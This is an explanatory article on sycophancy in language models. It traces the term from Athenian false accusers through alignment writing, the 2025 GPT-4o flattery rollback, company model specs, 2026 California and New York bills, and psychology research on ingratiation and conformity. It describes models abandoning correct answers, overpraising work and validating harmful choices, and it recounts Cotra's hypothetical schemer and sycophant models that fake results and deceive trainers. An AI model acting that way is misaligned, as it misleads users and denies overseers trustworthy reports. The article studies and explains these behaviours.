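# Sycophancy in language models: where the term comes from and whether it names one phenomenon

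## What is called sycophancy, and four ways it could be one thing

In AI research, sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users, flatter them or approve of their conduct when the truth or sound judgment calls for something else. Language models are the programs that produce the text in chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers borrowed the word from ordinary English, where a sycophant is a self-serving flatterer. They now apply it to a wide range of behaviour and disagree about whether that behaviour is one phenomenon or several.

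Three invented exchanges show the range of behaviour called sycophancy. In the first, Ruth asks an assistant for the total cost of a weekend away for six people at £47 each. The assistant correctly answers £282. Ruth replies that this looks wrong to her, but she doesn't point to a mistake or offer another figure. The assistant apologises for the confusion and changes the total to £272.

Later that evening she pastes in a poem she wrote about her grandmother's garden. It rhymes "rose" with "grows" and ends by saying that time flies. The assistant calls it brilliant and says she has a born poet's ear.

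Then Ruth brings up Dana, an old friend who has just lost her job and is gloomy company. Ruth has told Dana that the trip is off, but the others are going without her. She asks whether this was wrong. The assistant replies that Ruth was looking after the mood of the group, that setting boundaries takes courage, and that she has no reason to feel guilty.

Researchers call all three replies sycophancy, and have a narrower term for each. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering new evidence. Sycophantic praise is unwarranted compliments to the user or the user's work. The reply about Dana is social sycophancy, the term *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses for excessive protection of a user's self-image. *ELEPHANT* opens with a case much like Dana's, in which a user had pretended to a girlfriend to be broke and unemployed, and OpenAI's GPT-4o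 attributed the pretence to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

A fourth term, sycophantic agreement, means endorsing a claim that the model would reject if the user had not made it. Suppose Ruth had begun by saying that she made the total £272, and the assistant had said yes. That would be sycophantic agreement. If she had said £282 and the assistant had said yes, the agreement would be genuine. The two replies look alike because each confirms the user's number. A single reply can also combine several of these behaviours. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model answers that the user is brilliant and that the result is 5.

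Ruth's three exchanges differ in three important ways. Arithmetic can show whether the bill is right but not whether the poem is good, and people judge the treatment of Dana by moral standards they may not share. Ruth disputed the correct sum, but she never claimed her poem was good. The person who stands to lose most from the reply about Dana is not in the conversation.

Even so, people regularly use "sycophancy" for all of these behaviours, and the word would cover Ruth's whole evening. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, applies the term to flattery and also to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used an automatic classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to judge sycophancy in real conversations. According to a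 passage from Anthropic's report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and describes sycophancy as a "fragmented construct". A construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from several measures, as psychologists infer anxiety from symptoms and answers to questions. It is fragmented when different studies use the same label for behaviours that differ in form, mechanism and measurement.

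### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and sycophancy could enter at any of them.

They start with a base model, which they train only to predict text. The model works through an enormous body of writing and estimates, at each point, which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. After each estimate, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The trained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations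 and a convention on plant varieties.

No one has yet rewarded such a model for pleasing a user, but it could have learned what deference looks like from its training text. That text presumably includes obliging shop assistants, gushing reviews and people who back down in arguments.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which means further training on narrower material, in this case questions paired with good answers written by people or by other models. The task is still to predict the next token, but every document is now a request followed by a helpful reply, so the model learns to respond in that form. It may also pick up the manners of the people who wrote the replies.

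Example answers give a model something to imitate, but they do not tell it which of two acceptable replies is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, adds that information. People see a prompt with two responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a preference model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, explain how the scores relate to the choices. Take the difference between the scores of responses A and B, and pass it through the logistic function:

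P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent, and if A scores three points higher, it is about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the preference model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The assistant then writes responses to new prompts, and the preference model scores them in place of the raters. A reinforcement-learning procedure changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

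The score is one number, so it doesn't record whether a rater picked an answer because it was accurate, clear or nice to hear. If raters favour agreement even some of the time, the preference model can learn to score it higher, and RLHF will then train the language model to agree more. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real objective, and optimising a proxy too hard is a common way for this kind of training to go wrong.

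Developers call all training after text prediction post-training, and it now includes more than RLHF. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, the model is rewarded on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems. Companies also combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its written rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answers, and notes that the relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour. An assistant might therefore learn to stand by its answers to mathematics problems from one signal and to overpraise poems from another.

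### Four questions in one

"Is sycophancy one phenomenon?" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

It can be a question about definitions, namely whether a single description fits the wrong sum, the overpraised poem and the reply about Dana, while leaving out ordinary kindness and agreement with a user who is right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose defining sycophancy as behaviour that puts affirming the user's beliefs, preferences or self-concept first, in a way that reduces "epistemic integrity", meaning grounding in truth, evidence and appropriate correction. Cheng and colleagues propose a definition based on the protection of self-image. But even a perfect definition would leave open whether the behaviours it covers are related. For example, defining a weed as a plant growing where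 a gardener does not want it is clear and useful, but implies nothing about whether dandelions and bindweed are related.

Sycophancy could be one thing in the sense that its behaviours vary together across models. A researcher could test this by scoring a few dozen models on capitulation, praise and social sycophancy. If the models that give in most readily on arithmetic also overpraise poems the most, then one score helps predict another, and it makes sense to call some models more sycophantic than others. If the rankings are unrelated, a model's overall "sycophancy score" averages things that have little to do with each other, and it will depend mostly on which tests the researcher included.

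The three replies might also share an internal mechanism. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes. One pattern in the activations, something like "give this person what they want to hear", might produce all three replies, or each reply might have its own pattern. Researchers can test this by strengthening or weakening a pattern and watching which behaviours change. Vennemeyer and colleagues observe that many earlier researchers assumed agreement and praise came from a single process, while others studied them as separate behaviours without asking whether they were.

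Last, the question can be whether the same feature of training produced all the behaviours. This question about origins is easy to confuse with the one about mechanism, which is about how the finished model works. The same feature of training could produce behaviours that rely on different mechanisms, just as one accident can cause both a scar and a limp.

Loose wording hides these differences. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for instance, treats explicit praise and social sycophancy as measures of "the same underlying tendency" to flatter and affirm users. That tendency might be a correlation across models, a shared pattern of activations or a common product of training. Each reading needs a different experiment, and a result that refuted one might not refute the others.

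### What medicine can lend

Medicine has long experience of names that turned out to cover too much or too little.

The name diabetes was once used for more than one disorder. Arima, Cheetham and colleagues (2022), in *Changing the name of diabetes insipidus*, trace the word to Demetrius of Apameia, who used it in antiquity for a condition in which the patient passes water like a siphon. Much later, physicians noticed that some patients' urine was sweet and others' was not, and so distinguished diabetes mellitus from diabetes insipidus. The two share a conspicuous symptom but have different causes. Diabetes mellitus is a failure to regulate blood sugar. Diabetes insipidus involves arginine vasopressin, a hormone that limits how much urine the kidneys produce. It can also be divided by cause, since some patients make too little of the hormone and others have kidneys that do not respond to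 it.

The shared name harmed patients. Hospital staff who knew only the common disease sometimes measured these patients' blood sugar repeatedly, and in several cases withheld desmopressin, the drug that replaces the missing hormone. Some patients died. In a survey of more than 1,000 people with the hormone-deficient form, 85 per cent wanted a new name. Arima and colleagues proposed two names, "arginine vasopressin deficiency" and "arginine vasopressin resistance", to describe what had gone wrong in each form.

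Tuberculosis is the opposite case, in which conditions with separate names turned out to be one disease. *Brain Tuberculosis* recounts that Greek physicians called the wasting disease of the lungs phthisis. Swollen glands in the neck were called scrofula, or the king's evil, and a collapse of the vertebrae became Pott's disease, after the surgeon who described it in 1779. The same bacterium can cause all three, but a cough, a lump in the neck and a bent spine look unrelated, and a patient may have one without the others. Physicians began to see these symptoms as a single disease only in the 1820s, and the word "tuberculosis" followed in 1839.

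So symptoms that fit one description may have different causes, and a single cause may produce symptoms that look nothing alike. A condition can also deserve a name without having a single cause. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* contrasts the progressive paralysis of late syphilis, whose symptoms all arise from one underlying cause, with high blood pressure, which does not fit that model. Doctors still find the term "high blood pressure" useful because they can measure blood pressure.

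The same separations are possible in language models. Suppose raters like being told that they are right and also like being told that they are talented. RLHF could then instil both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and models with more of this training would show more of both. The two behaviours would have a common cause and be correlated, but they could still lack a common mechanism, because each could depend on its own pattern of activations.

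Or suppose that a base model has learned from its pretraining text to represent what a listener would like to hear. Fine-tuning on overly polite example answers might connect that representation to capitulation, and RLHF might later connect it to praise. Capitulation and praise would then share a mechanism, even though they came from different stages of training.

The lack of a correlation can also mislead. A developer embarrassed by reports of wrong sums might train an assistant on thousands of conversations in which it stands by its arithmetic. Its capitulation score would fall, but its opinion of Ruth's poem would not change. Someone comparing models afterwards might conclude that the two behaviours had never been connected, when the developer had only suppressed one effect of a shared cause.

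Which answer matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two assistants by a published sycophancy score needs to know whether the behaviours vary together. For a company writing rules for its model, a good definition is enough. The developer who fixed the arithmetic has a harder problem, because Ye and colleagues warn that a fix for agreement may not affect praise of the user's character or abilities. The developer would have to know what the two behaviours share inside the model, or what in training produced them, to predict whether what the assistant tells Ruth about Dana will improve at all.

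## How the word came to be applied to language models

### From prosecutor to flatterer

In classical Athens, a *sykophantes* was a person who brought malicious or unfounded prosecutions. The city had no police force and only a few public prosecutors, so most cases depended on private citizens taking offenders to court. Some citizens abused this by prosecuting people in the hope of being paid if they won, or by taking bribes to drop cases. A sycophant might also bring a charge for a client who did not want to be publicly involved.

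Athenians tried to discourage the practice in several ways. A prosecutor had to pay a fine if he abandoned a case or won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes, and a citizen could prosecute someone for being a sycophant. The comic playwright Aristophanes mocked the type in several plays. In *The Acharnians*, a visitor from Boeotia buys a sycophant to take home, as a typical Athenian product that he can't get there.

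The word appears to combine the Greek for "fig" with a verb meaning "to show", but nobody knows what figs had to do with it. Plutarch, writing centuries later, thought that Athens had once banned the export of figs and that the first sycophants informed on people who broke the ban. Another theory is that a false accuser shakes money out of a victim as a farmer shakes figs out of a tree. A third involves an obscene gesture known as the fig. Scholars generally think these stories were invented after people had forgotten the original meaning. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) repeats the export story without mentioning the dispute.

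Historians also disagree about what made someone a sycophant. In 1990 Robin Osborne challenged the usual picture of sycophants as people who prosecuted for money. He argued that the word was a term of abuse for vexatious prosecutors, and that Athens needed its volunteer prosecutors. David Harvey replied in the same volume that the desire for money was central to what Athenians meant by the word. Researchers who study language models face a similar choice between identifying sycophancy by motive and identifying it by conduct.

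The word "sycophant" entered English and French in the mid-sixteenth century, and at first it meant a false accuser in both. French and modern Greek have kept that sense. In English the meaning shifted towards flattery, probably because Greek comedies had sometimes merged the sycophant with another stock character, the parasite, who lived off richer people by flattering them. Renaissance writers used both senses, but "flatterer" eventually replaced "false accuser" as the English meaning.

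The accuser and the flatterer both say false things for their own benefit. Batzner and colleagues point out that this idea of calculated insincerity assumes a human with a motive. That assumption carried over when people began to use the word for machines.

### A motive, a tendency and a failure of truthfulness

Computer scientists were using the word by 1997, when B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published "Silicon Sycophants", an experiment on computers that flatter their users. The word took on a different meaning in writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

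*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) gives an early and much-repeated example. In it, an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has to choose using interviews and work trials, without CVs or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes. The "sycophants" want to make the child happy in the short term, or to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions, regardless of what happens later.

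The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, and the applicants stand for the different models that training might produce. All three kinds could do equally well in training, but for different reasons, so the trainers could not tell them apart by watching their behavior. Cotra defines a sycophant model as one that pursues human approval "very literally and single-mindedly".

Cotra's examples are very different from Ruth's case. A financial adviser model puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. A biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly supply the countermeasures. A journalism model fabricates video interviews to support exciting stories. None of these models flatters anyone or gives in to anyone's opinion. A schemer could also flatter its trainers if that helped it get through training. So the reply that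 changed Ruth's total to £272 doesn't, on its own, show whether the assistant is a sycophant in Cotra's sense.

Cotra acknowledges that more optimistic researchers doubt that models will have such goals at all, and so find the three characters too anthropomorphic. Others still adopted the characters, and a later alignment talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, retells the story with the same three groups of candidates but focuses mainly on the schemers.

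Cotra may not have been the first alignment writer to use the word, and histories of the term start with different works. Ye and colleagues cite Cotra's essay as an example of early AI safety writing that kept the idea of a scheming or self-interested agent. Batzner and colleagues instead credit *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) with introducing sycophancy as a systematic bias that comes from RLHF.

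In that paper, Perez and colleagues use the word differently, to mean a model's tendency to repeat back the answer a user seems to prefer. They could measure this without establishing a motive. They put a short biography before a question, such as one describing a 38-year-old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT, and recorded whether the answer matched the view such a person would be likely to hold.

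Sycophancy in Perez's sense can be identified without knowing whether an answer is true. A model that supports a tax cut when the user sounds conservative and opposes it when the user sounds liberal is sycophantic, even if neither answer contains a factual error. Perez and colleagues worried that models could create echo chambers. Batzner and colleagues object that tests of this kind can fail to distinguish sycophancy from personalisation, since users often want answers fitted to them.

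A year later, Sharma and colleagues added truth to the definition, describing sycophancy as giving responses that match the user's beliefs in preference to truthful ones. This definition fits the wrong bill very well but the tax cut badly, and it hardly applies to the poem, since Ruth had stated no belief for the assistant to match. Their experiments went beyond this definition, though. One measured whether a model's feedback on a piece of writing changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it.

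Within two years, "sycophancy" had referred to a motive, a measurable tendency and a failure of truthfulness. The Ponzi-scheme adviser is an example of the motive but not obviously of the tendency. The model with two opinions on tax shows the tendency without a failure of truthfulness. Researchers could move between these meanings without noticing because all three seem to apply in the most familiar case, where a model trained on human approval agrees with a user's mistake.

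Most researchers have since stopped defining sycophancy by its motive. Ye and colleagues explain that studies now generally treat it as a pattern in what a model writes, because experimenters can rarely observe intent. Some researchers have also stopped using the word. Batzner and colleagues note that Lim and Lee called the behaviour "sycophancy" in an August 2024 draft and "agreeableness bias" in the October version. Batzner and colleagues recommend such neutral terms for any study that doesn't ask people how they perceive the model's responses, and none of the studies they reviewed did.

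But the more common change was to broaden the word's meaning. A definition that depends on a correct answer does not help someone studying advice about friendships, so researchers looked for other standards, such as the excessive protection of self-image in *ELEPHANT*. They also added subtypes. Du and colleagues (2025) divide sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective kinds, while Sharma and colleagues had separated changes to answers, changes to feedback and the copying of users' errors. Ye and colleagues found that such schemes overlap but do not correspond neatly. Shi and colleagues (2026) classify sycophancy as a kind of deception because it can leave users with false beliefs. Cotra's account had already included deception, but as a result of the model's pursuit of approval.

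### The GPT-4o update

Most people outside the field first heard the word in the spring of 2025. On 25 April (the date given in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*), OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive and effective. Users soon noticed that it was praising them extravagantly, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days.

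OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which announced the withdrawal on 29 April, calls the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and says it was often described as sycophantic. OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025) quoted these remarks in a blog entry with the same title. He thought the post rather thin but considered it notable that OpenAI had published anything. He called the model's behaviour "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

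"Disingenuous" recalls the old sense of "sycophant", someone who doesn't mean what he says. That is an odd description of a language model, as at least one writer noticed. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) calls the flattery "obviously insincere" and adds, in brackets, "as if a model could be sincere".

On 2 May OpenAI published a second, longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The first post had dealt mostly with the model's manner, which was too flattering and agreeable and could make people uncomfortable. The second post widened the word "sycophancy" to cover fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. According to Constellation Research, OpenAI had concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk.

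That is a considerable change in three days. An assistant can urge someone to send a furious email without complimenting them or accepting a false statement. The second post makes sense if the common element is pleasing the user in the moment, but it grouped under one heading behaviours that researchers had hardly begun to measure together.

The word was already in use in AI, but the episode seems to have settled what the public understands by it. Ye and colleagues compared academic publications with Google searches and found that academic interest began to rise in 2024, before the largest peaks in public searches in 2025 and 2026. Much of the early research was about models that agreed with users' claims, whereas the model that made the news mainly flattered its users.

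Later explanations combine Cotra's wording with OpenAI's. Georgetown Law defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, especially by giving "overly flattering or agreeable" responses. The first half of that definition comes from Cotra, who was describing a hidden goal that might lead a model to fake its results. The second half comes from OpenAI, which was describing a tone that any user could notice. Readers who see the two together could easily assume that the tone is evidence of the goal.

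### What companies tell their models

When OpenAI released the update, it already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Ye and colleagues collected the wording on sycophancy from successive versions. The May 2024 version instructed the assistant not to say yes to everything "like a sycophant". By February 2025, the Model Spec had a section on sycophancy, which said that the assistant is there to help users, not flatter them, and should not change its stance solely to agree. It should be like a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

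Ye and colleagues see a gradual expansion in these documents, from agreement with the user's positions to the treatment of the user as a person, and they place the February 2025 section at the early end. The quotations only partly support this, since the February text already mentions both flattery and praise, two months before the GPT-4o update. Guidance on emotion came later, in a passage added in October 2025 that instructs the assistant to affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

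OpenAI has also softened its wording on white lies. The April 2025 Model Spec ruled them out and referred the reader to the section on sycophancy. The December 2025 version warns only against carrying white lies to the point where they "amount to sycophancy" and work against the user, which implies that some white lies do not amount to sycophancy. The April wording would stop an assistant from calling Ruth's poem brilliant if it had judged the poem ordinary, while the December wording would require someone to decide whether the compliment was bad for her.

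Anthropic's constitution sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The closest that Ye and colleagues found to a mention of sycophancy in the 2023 version is a principle favouring whichever response is least intended to build a relationship with the user. The January 2026 version uses the word itself, telling Claude to avoid being sycophantic or trying to foster "excessive engagement". This appears in a passage about users' wellbeing that also mentions flattery, manipulation, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns. The constitution discusses honesty separately and does not explicitly connect it to sycophancy.

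According to Ye and colleagues, OpenAI treats sycophancy as a failure to be an accurate source of information, and Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in someone the user trusts. The practical difference may be small, because giving a wrong sum would break Anthropic's rules on honesty even if nobody called it sycophancy. But the two documents apply the word differently. Giving in over the bill is a central case for OpenAI, while the reply about Dana, which helps Ruth feel comfortable about shutting out a friend, is closer to what Anthropic's passage describes. Ye and colleagues add that neither company clearly addresses less obvious forms, such as selective framing or leaving out the other side of an argument.

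### Three bills

In 2026, legislators in California and New York considered bills that defined sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed the bills in May and observed that the definitions described sycophancy's consequences for the user but did not specify the behaviours that caused them. Two of the bills have since become law, and neither kept that approach.

California's SB 1119 is about children's use of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, sets out the bill's text as it stood in late June. That text defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A chatbot was "excessively sycophantic" if it did this so much that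 it would probably substantially damage the user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

The second definition came from consumer protection rather than AI research. California law already used almost the same words to define a "dark pattern", an interface that manipulates its users (for instance, by making a subscription easy to start and nearly impossible to cancel). The committee also quoted a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI developers that sycophantic outputs are dark patterns. The letter's list of concerns, from validating doubts to urging impulsive action, follows OpenAI's second post on GPT-4o almost word for word, so the company's description of its own mistake became part of the case for regulating the industry.

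A definition based on effects appeals to legislators, who care about what happens to children rather than how a chatbot words its replies. It is also hard to comply with, because the same remark might undermine one child's judgement and not another's. Ye and colleagues object that a company would have to know which behaviours impair autonomy before it could prevent them, and the bill gave no guidance on that.

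Legislators removed the definition during the summer. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records two further amendments, on 17 and 28 August, and the act that the governor signed on 10 September does not contain the word "sycophantic". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators, from 1 July 2027, to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. The same list of behaviours has separate items for encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support and for claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship.

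The new wording is narrower and much easier to apply. An auditor can compare a compliment with the homework that prompted it, without finding out how the compliment affected the child. But the law now covers only one of the behaviours that researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that at first objected to a child's wrong answer and then accepted it would not break the rule on praise, unless it also praised the child effusively.

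The position in New York is less settled. Ye and colleagues found language similar to California's in A10379, a bill on unsafe chatbot features for minors, as introduced in March. The New York State Senate's copy of a later version shows that the committee had amended the bill at least twice, so the March definition may not be the one legislators approved. Both houses passed the bill in June, the Senate unanimously, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. It still needed the governor's signature. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), the bill requires operators to work out whether a user is a minor and to keep minors away from features that simulate emotional relationships.

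California's AB 2392, which the governor signed on 30 September, keeps the word "sycophancy". The law covers AI systems that public colleges and universities buy. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2392* (2026) defines sycophancy as a system's tendency to "overly agree with, validate, or flatter a user", including one whose ideas are inaccurate or illegal, "for the primary purpose of optimizing engagement". A working group has until 1 January 2028 to recommend purchasing standards, which must rule out systems that put engagement ahead of factual accuracy by using "excessive sycophancy".

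This is the broadest of the California definitions, covering agreement, validation and flattery. It does not require showing that the user was harmed, and Ruth's whole evening could qualify. However, "excessive" is redundant in "excessive sycophancy", because sycophancy already means too much agreement. The working group will have to decide how much sycophancy counts as excessive.

The purpose requirement is harder to apply because the definition does not specify whose purpose counts. The natural candidate is the company that built the system, but a company can produce a model that flatters users without intending to. OpenAI says it was trying to improve the model's personality with the GPT-4o update and gave too much weight to short-term feedback. If a court accepted that explanation, the best-known case of sycophancy in a language model might fall outside California's legal definition of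 the word.

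## What psychology contributes: ingratiation, conformity, acquiescence and face

"Sycophancy" is an everyday word, and psychologists have no established theory of it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to write a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. They found so little research on the concept that they took some of their material from five online dictionaries. All five define the word, or a closely related one, in terms of praise or flattery. Four specify that the person praised is powerful or important, and two that the praise is insincere. None mentions agreeing with a false statement, which is what most researchers studying sycophancy in language models have measured.

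Rehani and colleagues dropped their questions about how sincere and natural a chatbot seemed because people's answers did not relate consistently to their other ratings. The finished scale therefore leaves out insincerity, which two of the dictionaries treat as essential.

Psychologists have studied the parts of sycophancy for decades under other names. Ingratiation is trying to make someone like you. Conformity is moving towards other people's answers, and acquiescence is a habit of saying yes. Face is the self-image that people protect, both their own and each other's, when they interact.

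### Ingratiation

The social psychologist Edward Jones gave ingratiation its modern definition in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. He described it as strategic behaviour "illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" in how they see one's personal qualities. The main tactics he identified were praise, opinion conformity (voicing the other person's views as one's own) and favours.

Jones also counted presenting oneself in a good light as ingratiation, but later researchers usually treat it separately, partly because of an experiment he ran with Godfrey and Lord in 1986. They had 50 pairs of Princeton students who were strangers talk for 20 minutes and meet again a week later. Before the second conversation, they told one student in each pair to try either to be liked or to seem highly competent. Students who tried to be liked rose from 6.55 to 7.35 in their partners' ratings of likeability,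 on a ten-point scale, while their competence ratings hardly changed. Students who tried to seem competent were rated almost no more competent than before, and their likeability ratings fell from 5.85 to 5.15.

Jones thought that agreement flatters most when it follows disagreement, because the other person then seems to have won the speaker over. The assistant that told Ruth £282 and then changed its answer to £272 followed that pattern, though nothing in the exchange suggests that it planned to.

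For Jones the plan, or at least the purpose, was what mattered. Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car and plain helpfulness if you don't. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching. Vonk adds that people often ingratiate themselves without realising it, and that their targets are slower than onlookers to notice. So ingratiation requires a goal, but the goal need not be a conscious one. (Whether "sycophancy" also requires a motive is a separate dispute.)

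### Flattering the chief executive

The best field evidence comes from *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006), which analysed 1,012 survey replies from senior managers at large American companies. Thirteen questions measured ingratiation towards the chief executive. For example, managers reported how often they had complimented the chief executive's insight, whether they had done him a personal favour, and how far they expressed agreement with his strategic views when they did not completely share them.

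The more managers ingratiated themselves, the more likely they were to win seats on the boards of other companies where their chief executive was a director. Ingratiation could partly offset the disadvantage of not having gone to an elite university or belonged to the right clubs, or of being a woman or from an ethnic minority.

The answers also show that managers who flattered the chief executive tended to agree and do favours too, closely enough that a single factor (one underlying dimension inferred from the correlations) accounted for all thirteen questions. Westphal and Stern also followed 226 managers to a second company, where the managers sat on the board. Ingratiation towards the first chief executive correlated at 0.42 with ingratiation towards the second, so the behaviour seems to depend partly on the manager. Flattery and opinion conformity can therefore form one trait in people,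 at least when both are aimed at the same person for the same reward.

The measure has a weakness that researchers on language models will recognise. Four of the questions were about how often managers had challenged or disagreed with the chief executive, and fewer challenges meant a higher ingratiation score. A manager who sincerely thought the strategy was good would have scored like one who was pretending. Westphal and Stern checked the answers against the chief executives' reports, and in 416 pairs the two matched well. But the chief executives could confirm only that managers had agreed with them, not whether the agreement was sincere.

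In *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern addressed this more directly by studying praise and agreement that overstated the speaker's real opinion. They surveyed 451 chief executives and more than 3,000 managers and directors who dealt with them. According to Social Science Space, colleagues admitted to an average of 3.64 compliments in a year that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's strategic insight. In a preliminary interview, one manager recalled praising a chief executive for leading his company through a difficult period. The manager thought the recovery might have been due mainly to improving industry conditions, but didn't say so.

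Higher-status chief executives received more flattery. The more they received, the more highly they rated their own judgement relative to how others rated it, and the less likely they were to change strategy when their companies did badly. Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, reports that heavily flattered chief executives of underperforming firms were up to 64 per cent more likely to lose their jobs. Overconfident people may also attract flatterers. A survey cannot entirely rule this out, although the researchers measured the later changes in strategy over several years.

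A language model can produce the same outward behaviour. It praises and agrees, and the feedback experiment by Sharma and colleagues showed that it can fit its verdict to its audience. Beyond that, the comparison is much weaker, because the manager flatters someone who can help him get a board seat, while Ruth has nothing comparable to offer the model. The closest thing to the chief executive's favour is the reward during training, which came mostly from other people's judgements of other conversations, before Ruth opened the chat.

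A flatterer's private opinion is harder to establish. The *Daily Herald*'s *Bosses, be warned* describes research by Westphal and colleagues on managers who flatter a chief executive and then criticise the same person to journalists. Resentment may distort the criticism, so it may not be the manager's true opinion either, but we assume that the manager has one. If a model praises a poem to its author and criticises it to a stranger, we know that its reply depends on the audience, but we don't yet know whether it concealed an opinion.

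### Conformity

Ruth's assistant gave up a correct answer, as many students did in the best-known experiments on conformity. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) placed 123 male students, one at a time, in a group of about eight others, where everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The differences were easy to see, at least three-quarters of an inch. But the other students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject's turn.

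Subjects gave a wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of those rounds, compared with 0.7 per cent for students who judged the lines alone. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and slightly more yielded on at least eight of the twelve rounds. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, later researchers found that conformity had declined somewhat in North America and varied somewhat between cultures, but they still found a good deal of it wherever they ran the experiment.

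Asch interviewed the students afterwards and found that they had yielded for different reasons. Some had decided that the group must be right. One said that his own choice often still looked best, "but I figured they were right". Others knew that the group was wrong but couldn't bear to stand out. A very few seemed not to have noticed that they were yielding. Some went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results.

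Other students came to believe the group was right but still reported what they saw, because they thought honesty required it. So a subject could agree aloud while disagreeing in private, or the reverse. Asch compared the term "social influence" to words such as "digestion", which cover a wide range of processes.

Interviews are an unreliable way to sort people by motive, though. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch notes that every subject who yielded underestimated how often he had done so.

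In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard used experiments to try to separate the reasons people conform. They distinguished normative influence, which is pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which is taking what other people say as evidence about the world. A student might go along with a group of seven to be liked or avoid ridicule, which is normative influence, or because he thinks seven people are probably more reliable than one, which is informational influence.

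Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students judge lines much as Asch's had, and the others' answers were wrong in 24 rounds. Some students sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights on a panel that they took to be the other students' answers. A third group also used the buttons, but Deutsch and Gerard told them that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams out of twenty would win theatre tickets.

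Students made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Because students behind the partitions could not see each other's reactions, Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of the remaining yielding to informational influence. Students in teams averaged 12.47 errors, more than half of the possible total, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the fifteen team members spontaneously mentioned feeling an obligation to the others.

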